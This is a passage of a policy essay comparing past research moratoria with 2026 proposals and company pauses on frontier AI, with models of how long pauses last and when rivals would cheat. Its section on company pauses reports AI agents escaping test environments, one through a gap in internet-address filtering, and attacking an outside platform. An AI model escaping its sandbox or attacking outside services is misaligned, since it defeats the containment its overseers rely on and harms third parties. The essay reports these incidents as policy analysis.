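| Fetal tissue transplants, 1988 | None | Nearly 5 years | Experts' answers to ten questions | Health secretary | Halt continues | None | Federal funding | Example of officials overruling experts |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 1 year, later none | Almost 3 years | None agreed | Each government | Tests may resume | None | Fear of blame and of rival tests | Argument against uninspected pauses |
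| Nuclear tests, 1992 | 9 months | 34 years so far | From 1995, a test ban treaty in force | President | At first limited tests; since 1996 the halt continues unless another country tests | Up to 15 tests, none carried out | Law, then presidential choice | Evidence that weapons can last without tests |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year | "Solutions", undefined | The signatories | Work resumes | None | Voluntary | Argument against another pause in 2014 |
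| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Under a year (estimate) | 38 months | New federal policy | White House and departments | Halt continues | 10 of 21 projects | Federal funding | Senate dispute over Wuhan |
| Dangerous pathogens, 2025 | 120 days to write a policy | Over 18 months so far | New policy, then also guidance and a review body | White House and agencies | Halt continues | Agencies report them to the White House | Federal funding | Both camps dispute what it stopped |
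| Heritable editing, 2019 call | Perhaps 5 years | Never adopted | Evaluation and national consensus | Each nation | Halt continues | None | None | Some writers treated 2024 as a deadline |
| Heritable editing, US budget provision | 1 year | 11 budgets so far | None | Congress | Provision lapses | None | Regulator may not consider applications | Criticised as a blanket denial |
| Swiss GM crops, 2005 | 5 years | 21 years so far | None | Parliament | Moratorium lapses | None | National law | Mark of quality, or brake on progress |
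| Geoengineering, 2010 | None | 16 years so far | Adequate science and rules | Nobody | Halt continues | Small studies | None | Both camps dispute its scope |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | None | 2 years so far | Compelling evidence of safety | Nobody named | Halt continues | None | Voluntary | Starting point for work on rules |

### Fixed dates

Eight of these pauses took effect with a stated length or an official estimate, and in none did the work resume on that first date. Cambridge came closest, with a single extension that the scientists accepted. The bird flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, and the Swiss parliament has extended a five-year pause to at least 25 years. An end date can still force a decision, as it did in California on human cloning, but legislators may decide to make the halt permanent.

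An end date is a poor guide to how long a measure will last. In *Temporary Legislation*, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2007) argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. Legislators can renew a temporary law and repeal a permanent one, so he finds "no necessary correlation" between the default and how long a law lasts. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006 it renewed most of the expiring powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001. Likewise, the Swiss moratorium has lasted 21 years, although it would lapse if parliament did nothing, while the recombinant DNA pause had no expiry date and ended in seven months.

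Gersen's main example is a 2002 law in which Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. He thought the law might have been unnecessary because the market had already recovered significantly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program*, Congress has since renewed it four times and it now runs until the end of 2027, which makes the example stronger than when Gersen wrote. Insurers pay no premiums for the government's cover, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* explains, so they have good reason to want it renewed. Swiss farmers who market their produce as GM-free have a similar interest in their moratorium.

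Sponsors may add end dates mainly to win votes. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills introduced in Congress between 2007 and 2009. About 13 per cent of the bills with time limits became law, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Some of the difference may be because sponsors put time limits on bills that were easier to pass anyway. But if an end date helps to get a halt adopted, its backers have a reason to offer one before they know how the halt will end.

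A very distant end date may reassure nobody. Gersen expects interest groups to treat a law with a ten-year term as permanent in its early years. Three gene therapy organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing in 2025, and scientists could easily view it the same way.

Research on treaties is more favourable to fixed terms. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that a limited term can make a promise credible, because governments may be unwilling to bind themselves for ever when they cannot foresee the costs. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), she reports that most of a random sample of 234 international agreements had an end date. The share was over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones, according to her book *The Continent of International Law*. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005),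 she found that governments use end dates more often when the future is uncertain and they are wary of risk, and less often when doing so is costly. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing agreements and institutions also affect the choice.

Her best example is coffee. In 1962 exporting and importing countries agreed on export quotas for a limited period. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. Both sides could accept the quotas for a few years because they would then bargain again. The countries changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

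The coffee countries had all chosen to cooperate, so a new agreement was a success for them. But most research pauses also bind people who never wanted one. Swiss farmers' organisations can see the moratorium's five extensions as proof that it is reliable, while a plant scientist can see them as proof that its end dates mean nothing. Koremenos's argument therefore applies best to a pause between governments, or among scientists who have agreed to stop, as in 2012.

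### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose that a pause has a term of length T, and that each time it expires, its backers renew it for another term with probability r. The first term is certain, the second happens with probability r, the third with probability r², and so on. The expected length is

T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r).

A six-month pause would therefore last 12 months on average if r is 0.5, 30 months if r is 0.8, and 60 months if r is 0.9. At r = 0.8, one pause in five would end after six months, and about two in five would last more than two years.

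The people who call a pause announce its term, T, but researchers have to estimate r, the chance that it will be renewed, and the best evidence is often what happened at earlier expiry dates. Laplace's rule of succession, one standard method, puts the chance of another renewal at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n renewals in a row. That is one half with no record and 6/7 after Switzerland's five renewals. If the chance stayed at 6/7, a pause starting a new five-year term would be expected to last 35 years, including later renewals. A minister who sincerely promises to stop after five years will struggle to change that estimate, because earlier ministers also announced end dates.

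Missed dates may also weaken compliance. Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, asked Italians how they would respond if their lockdown were extended. People were more likely to plan to comply less if the extension was longer than they had expected, and an extension shorter than expected had a smaller effect. Researchers under a funding pause may not behave like people confined to their homes, but if they do, officials who expect a policy to take three years will do less harm by saying so than by promising it within a year.

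The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that r stays the same. In *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen 2021), a public subsidy meant for a temporary problem grew until it was extremely hard to repeal, which suggests that r can rise as people come to depend on a measure. New evidence or an election can lower it.
- It assumes that every term is the same length, whereas Swiss extensions have varied.
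- It does not fit a pause that continues by default, such as the 2014 funding pause, because nobody has to renew it.
- It counts only months. A laboratory can plan for a firm twelve-month halt more easily than for a six-month halt with an even chance of each renewal, although both have the same expected length.

### Exit criteria

The pauses in the table that ended on roughly their own terms did so when people finished a document or agreed on rules, such as the Asilomar statement, the Cambridge board's report or the health department's 2017 framework. No pause in the table ended because somebody had shown that the research was safe. An exit criterion seems to help when it names something that people can complete, which the conditions for geoengineering do not.

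Even a task that people can complete gives limited protection. Officials can finish it late (as with the 2014 pause), add to it (as with the 2025 suspension), or ignore the answer (as with the fetal tissue panel).

Underhill and Ayres tested a related idea in an experiment with 1,639 American adults. Each participant read about one proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some laws had no end date. Others would expire after five years unless Congress renewed them, or unless the health department certified that they had worked.

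Underhill and Ayres found that neither a plain expiry date nor an expiry clause with an evaluation raised overall support for a law. Both made participants less likely to expect Congress to keep a law that had failed, but the clause with an evaluation did no better than the plain date. Expiry clauses made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. An end date may therefore persuade only one side of a dispute.

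The experiment gives only indirect evidence about research pauses. The participants, recruited online, were judging imaginary health laws that did not threaten their jobs. The law would also end unless it passed a test, whereas a typical research pause continues until somebody passes one. Still, the result counts against assuming that people will trust a halt more because its text mentions an evaluation.

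Scholars also disagree about whether legislators use the evidence that arrives during a temporary law. Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, because people often overestimate such risks at first and legislators can correct the law later. Kysar (2011) replies that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The Swiss research programme gathered evidence during the moratorium, which supports Gersen, but parliament's later extensions support Kysar's doubts about whether lawmakers use such evidence.

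### Bodies with authority and money

A halt can last longer than the body that is supposed to review it, as happened when the Ethics Advisory Board and Congress's committee on fetal research lost their funding.

However, assessors need authority as well as money. Those who assessed GM crops for the Swiss government and gain-of-function research for the NIH had public money but no power to end either halt.

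The clearest evidence that a review body's authority matters is the contrast between the fetal research commission of 1974, whose report ended a moratorium, and the fetal tissue panel of 1988, which could only advise. The administration in 1988 was also more hostile to the research, so authority may not fully explain the difference in outcome.

The Cambridge board had no binding authority either, but the council's moratorium was about to expire, so the councillors had to vote. A deadline for decision-makers can therefore compensate for their advisers' lack of authority. The officials who received the gain-of-function advice faced no such deadline.

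Those with the authority to end a moratorium can also renew it, as the Swiss parliament and several American presidents chose to do. The committee overseeing Harvard's SCoPEx balloon had enough influence to stop a flight, but it could not satisfy opponents who rejected the technology itself.

Judging by these cases, a body with the authority to decide matters more than a set date or a written criterion, as long as evidence or negotiation can settle the question. But politicians may grant that authority mainly when they are willing to accept any likely answer, in which case the pause might have ended well without the body.

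### Narrow scope

Narrow pauses give fewer people a reason to cheat. The best examples are the recombinant DNA pause and the 1963 test ban treaty, which still allowed underground explosions. But a narrow pause does not stop someone determined to do what it forbids, such as He Jiankui.

The cases give weaker support to the claim that a narrow scope prevents later disputes. The narrow pause of 2014 and the broad suspension of 2025 both led to arguments over which projects they should have stopped. Even in Cambridge, where the limits were clear, critics complained about the experiments the moratorium didn't cover.

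The dispute over Wuhan centered on an unclear definition and a decision made in private, so clear limits and published rulings on borderline cases probably prevent more recrimination than a narrow scope does.

### How people argue from past pauses

Later arguments about these pauses mostly take four forms. First, opponents often say that the pause was a permanent ban presented as temporary. They can point to repeated renewals, as in Switzerland, to conditions that nobody is required to assess, as in the IVF case, and to backers who openly want a permanent ban. They are right about the annually renewed ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but wrong about the recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses, which both ended within about a year.

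Opponents of the research are more likely to call a pause cosmetic, pointing to exemptions, narrow readings of its scope, and new rules that resemble the old practice. All three came up in the dispute over the 2014 pause, when the agency that funded the experiments also helped decide which ones to stop. If the term is short, opponents can call a halt cosmetic before it begins, as happened with the proposed five-year ban on cloning.

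Opponents of a pause also complain that it cost a lot and found nothing, as James Watson did about recombinant DNA. A pause invites this complaint when nobody is assigned to study the risk, or when its scope prevents that study. But a study that finds little danger is still useful, and the money spent on it is wasted if its findings are ignored.

The harm from a pause may also outlast it. *After the sunset*, a paper on temporary legislation, argues that such laws go on affecting behaviour after they expire. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, propose using a temporary law as a "nudge", which treats lasting influence as a benefit. The lasting influence of a research pause could be good or bad. Scientists might keep the safer methods they adopted during the halt, or never return to useful work they abandoned.

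Opponents of a pause and opponents of the research both argue that others ignored the pause. The first group concludes that stopping is pointless unless others stop too, and the second that only binding law will work. Both can make this argument about voluntary agreements and funding pauses, which leave some people, such as private IVF clinics after 1980, free to continue.

The nuclear moratorium of 1958 was also weak because the governments never agreed on a shared text or a notice period. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, calls clauses that set terms for leaving a treaty "pervasive". Such clauses can delay a departure long enough for politics to change. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but its rules kept the country in until November 2020, and the next president brought it back 107 days later.

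Leaving a treaty can also harm a state's later cooperation with the other members. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, the political scientist Averell Schmidt found that those members later ratify fewer agreements with a state that withdraws. The Soviet Union had no treaty to withdraw from in 1961, so neither restraint applied.

### Limits of the comparison

Fourteen cases are too few to separate the effect of one design feature from the effects of the others, especially since one pause never took effect and several are still running. The cases are also famous, and pauses tend to become famous when they overrun or cause a scandal. If a laboratory network stopped an experiment for two months and resumed on time, there would probably be little record of it, so the table may make fixed dates look less reliable than they are.

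The cases are not independent. Scientists who called for pauses on gene editing knew about Asilomar, and the officials who wrote the 2025 order were reacting to the 2014 pause. The stakes also ranged from a farm label to nuclear war, so people may tolerate a long halt in one case and oppose it in another.

People don't agree on how to measure a moratorium's success. The American nuclear testing moratorium has overrun its original nine months by more than 33 years, and many of its supporters would count that as its main achievement.

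## What current demands for an AI pause say about its length and its end

Most past research pauses stopped publicly funded work at a few laboratories. People who want to slow AI have to restrain rich private companies and, eventually, rival states. Their demands concern frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, and range from a 14-day wait to a prohibition with no end date.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

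In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories asked them to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

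During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. That was a task people could finish, like writing the rules at Asilomar. But the protocols also had to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories asked for a pause of "at least" six months, with no maximum, and did not say whether training could resume after six months if the protocols were unfinished.

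No leading company stopped training in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks they were right not to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own, so studying how to control them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair criticism of the timing, although experts could have written audit rules without stronger models.

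In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. They wanted the prohibition to stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They named no end date and nobody to judge whether the conditions had been met. The organisers of the 2015 gene-editing summit had used similar conditions, and nobody worked out how to measure those either. The scope of the prohibition is also uncertain, because developers may not know beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligent system.

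In the third statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, so that society would have "the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to stop. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The number of signatories later rose to 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

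Preparing the tools first is sensible, since the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 before agreeing on how to detect violations. But people can sign such a statement without agreeing on when to use the tools, for how long, or who should decide. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described "pacing" as the "more anodyne term" that all the frontier companies had settled on.

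### Waiting periods and a direct call to stop

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, but he was expressing a hope about the result rather than setting the length of a pause.

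Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He was more specific this time, proposing a law that would include a waiting period. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim was to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

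Anthropic adopted a shorter version "as an experiment", waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a hostile response by a Swedish mathematician, contains the passages on both waits. The 14-day wait has the simplest ending of any of these proposals, because work resumes when the time is up and nobody has to decide anything. In the legal version, the agency's discretion makes the length less predictable, but it also lets the agency act if 90 days proves too short.

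Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the start moved from November to January.

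The next day Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued for an actual pause in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. Overall, his group aims to prevent AI that could threaten humanity's survival from being built until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely.

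### What the companies have paused

OpenAI was the first of these companies to stop some training for safety reasons. In the summer of 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Separately, other OpenAI agents had escaped from a security test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

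Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that an internal policy had committed OpenAI to pausing model development if a model reached its "Critical" level of risk. The company first said it would slow work on its Astra model until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models meant for release. By 11 September customers were using Astra.

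*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the August safeguards soon proved insufficient. On 20 September an agent escaped its isolated test environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address requests and contacted a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its latest models, along with their internal use of tools, but ChatGPT stayed available to the public. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and said that it might pause again as models improved.

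OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with more safeguards, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. The company announced this on 23 October and said that frontier training no longer had access to the internet (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). That week two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

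OpenAI's researchers have little reason to fear that such a pause will never end, since each pause lasted about two weeks or less and ended once the company had added safeguards. People who fear the technology have less reason for confidence, because OpenAI decided what to pause, enforced the pause and judged when to end it, and its first set of fixes failed about a month after the August announcement.

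Anthropic had once made a broader promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to handle them safely. It withdrew its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, a change that Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes as having "dialed back that language". Anthropic only had to revise its own policy to do this, whereas lifting Cambridge's 1976 moratorium early would have required councillors to vote in public. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic has since paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, after its own models escaped from external security tests.

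| Demand or pause | Scope | Length | Exit criterion | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least 6 months | Audited safety protocols | Outside experts for the protocols; nobody named for the pause |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | None stated | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named |
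| Employee statement, July 2026 | Automated AI development | None stated | None | Nobody named |
| Waiting period proposed for law, November 2026 | Using a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | The period runs out | An agency could lengthen it |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | The period runs out | Anthropic |
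| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining its next model | At least 6 weeks | Better security and alignment | Anthropic |
| Lifland's proposal, December 2026 | AI research and development | None stated | A deal with China, or the failure of talks | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | New safeguards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and testing its latest models | 11 days | More safeguards | OpenAI |

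### Five years to write the conditions

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, has studied how governments could end a halt they had agreed with one another. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that China and the members of NATO cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and later relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps. He reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified what achievement would end the whole treaty. Their drafters had mainly written rules for a member that wanted to leave early.

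Finke grades seven ways of relaxing an agreement by four standards. The one he ranks first is accuracy, which is whether meeting the condition for relaxing the agreement would show that the risk had really fallen, even if companies or campaigners tried to manipulate the result. The second is how much freedom governments would keep. The third is verifiability, which is whether everyone could tell that the condition had been met, and the fourth is whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

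| Way of relaxing the agreement | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
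| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed limit scores badly on accuracy partly because companies that expect it to expire can spend the time preparing to speed up. Safety progress scores best, but Finke shows how hard it would be to turn into a test. In one study, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that relied on the first result would have relaxed the agreement too soon.

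He therefore recommends a first term of five years, during which a new international organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the member governments would have to accept them. If the governments could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

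A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might suddenly build such a data centre, and members would need time to respond. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

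This plan gives the new organisation a document to finish, and several earlier pauses ended with the completion of this kind of task. It also prevents the organisation from imposing a standard that governments never accepted. But governments that disagree about the risk today may still disagree in five years, and a country that wanted the cap to end could refuse every set of conditions. Finke also does not grade his preferred option on accuracy, the standard he considers most important, because its accuracy depends on what the organisation writes.

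### Why a two-country pause gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two rivals would voluntarily keep a pause. A leading country and a follower both stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding computer chips. The gap between their AI stays the same. But if the follower starts a secret programme late in the pause, it has more computing power than it had at the beginning and reaches the leader's frozen level faster. The leader therefore has less time to find out and respond.

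In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from them as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 months after two years.

Gan then asks when cheating would pay. He gives each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer from its rival gets 3.2, but if inspectors catch it in time, the rival restarts and the cheat gets only 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

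1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5, which means p ≥ 0.32.

Inspectors therefore need only about a one-in-three chance of catching a secret programme, but they must catch it before the follower catches up. As the catch-up time falls, monitoring has to be more intensive and so costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, since that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing. In the example, this buys enough monitoring to discover a secret programme after 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of discovery reaches the required 32 per cent after 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on, effective monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

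| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the limit of the model |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
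| The countries are equal, and a 12-month secret lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month secret lead is decisive | The pause cannot start |

Gan chose the values for illustration and writes that no evidence guides some of them, so the date is not a forecast. He also assumes a planned pause of 36 months, inspectors who never raise a false alarm, a leader that can restart at once, and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. When he replaces his mild estimates of danger with the much higher ones in the scenario he borrows, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if the follower cheated, so the threat of a restart does not deter cheating.

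Gan also makes an even more important assumption, that being overtaken for a time is a decisive loss. Yet in the same example, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists. If only that final result mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

Gan's mechanism is more convincing than the date. In his equations, the catch-up time during a pause falls only because computing power grows, so a treaty that limited new data centres as well as training could slow or stop that fall, though governments would find it harder to accept. He suggests cheaper monitoring, an earlier restart or a detection standard that gets stricter each year. His result is a warning about long pauses, including the AI Futures Project's plan for a halt from 2035 to 2040. It applies less directly to Finke's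 five-year term, because a cap on training would still let AI improve through better methods and data.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition that lasts at least until there is a consensus on safety, but none of the earlier pauses ended because somebody had shown that the research was safe. OpenAI's pauses, like the 2014 funding pause, ended once a set of protections was complete. OpenAI and Anthropic judge their own pauses, a conflict of interest like that of the NIH officials who ruled on the Wuhan experiments. Anthropic's 14-day wait stops a new model from helping with certain research, but researchers could plan that work in the meantime, much as the nuclear powers prepared for new tests while they negotiated.

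The first large difference is that companies pay for frontier AI themselves, whereas the US government could stop most gain-of-function research by withholding grants. An AI pause would therefore need a law, government control over chips, or companies that all stop together. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The biologists of 1974 could simply agree to stop in a letter. One advantage AI companies have over the biologists is that they can keep selling their existing models while training stops.

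The speed of AI development changes what counts as a long pause. The US health department took 38 months to replace the 2014 funding pause with a new policy. In the scenario Gan uses, AI goes from automating the engineering of AI models to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months. Officials working at the health department's pace would finish their rules long after that. A wait of a few weeks can also matter more than in biology. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

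A pause between states resembles the test moratoria between nuclear rivals, but an AI training run produces no tremor or radioactive fallout that instruments abroad could detect. Countries would have to declare their computing power and let inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Like Khrushchev, governments may fear that inspectors would spy on them, especially in the data centres that run their most valuable technology. Gan counts the cost of monitoring but not the loss of secrecy.

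Perhaps the least familiar difference is that the resources for AI research keep growing during a pause. Earlier pauses threatened to scatter research teams, but an AI company can end a pause with more chips than it had at the start and then move faster than ever. A pause that ends exactly on time could therefore be followed by a sudden jump in capability. Unlike a single end date, Finke's gradual increases in the cap would reduce that danger.

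Unlike geoengineers, AI researchers can learn a good deal during a halt by studying existing models, which Amodei calls an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. This work would be useful even if it didn't settle how a much stronger model would behave.

### Too short, or only for show

Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is almost worthless. If Anthropic is six generations of models away from AI that it can no longer stop, he writes, waiting 14 days for each generation would delay disaster by 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop the car.

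Lifland is less dismissive. His group's model gives these median estimates of how long each measure would delay two milestones, assuming companies kept up the waiting periods for as long as progress was rapid.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

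He calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice, though he wants a longer one. He estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Amodei could still be right that six weeks is a serious commercial sacrifice, but the cost of a delay to a company is a poor measure of how much safer it makes the world.

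Another complaint is that companies propose the pauses that suit them. A pause for everyone helps whoever is ahead by preserving their lead, and Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei's November essay, so investors do not seem to have expected his measures to hurt the company much.

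These interests do not show that the warnings are false. Axios reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about danger, which suggests that they thought such talk was bad for business. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work also hoped to avoid outside control, and they kept their promise. The better safeguard is to let outsiders check what a company stopped and how it used the time. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators to do this. They can confirm that a 14-day wait took place, but their confirmation does not make the wait long enough.

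### Never restarting, or losing to China

Opponents of a pause may fear that governments that stop frontier training will never allow it again. The 2025 statement gives them good reason, since nobody has the job of deciding that a scientific consensus exists. A treaty with no exit terms could be worse because, as Finke points out, international law normally gives a country no right to leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it.

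This fear is weaker for other designs. OpenAI has already restarted twice, and Anthropic's waiting period ends automatically. Under Finke's plan, governments would have to agree to continue after five years, although the Swiss moratorium on GM crops shows that legislators may do so repeatedly. Lifland would resume if talks with China failed, but somebody would have to decide that they had, and people who wanted to keep racing could declare failure early.

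Governments give most weight to the objection that China would overtake a country that stopped. Amodei gives this as a reason not to pause, writing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei still argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, including tighter controls on chips.

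The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a pause by American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. Gan's example supports this up to a point. A leader that stopped alone would stay ahead for 12 months, twice its original lead, or for about 15 months if thefts and leaks spread its ideas half as fast.

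How much a country gains by pausing alone depends on what happens after one side finishes. If the first country to build the most advanced AI can then protect everyone from the other country's AI, pausing alone for 12 months and doing safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario from 80 per cent to 29. A joint pause of the same length does only slightly better, lowering it to 27. If the other country's AI stays dangerous until it finishes too, pausing alone lowers the chance only from 99 per cent to 94. These figures assume a very pessimistic starting point, but they show why pausing alone might achieve little.

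Lifland accepts that the American lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary. He wants the United States to stop first to make a deal more likely, and he would give up the pause if China refused a deal. Eisenhower's conditional halt to nuclear testing in 1958 was a similar offer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing before the two sides agreed on a treaty.
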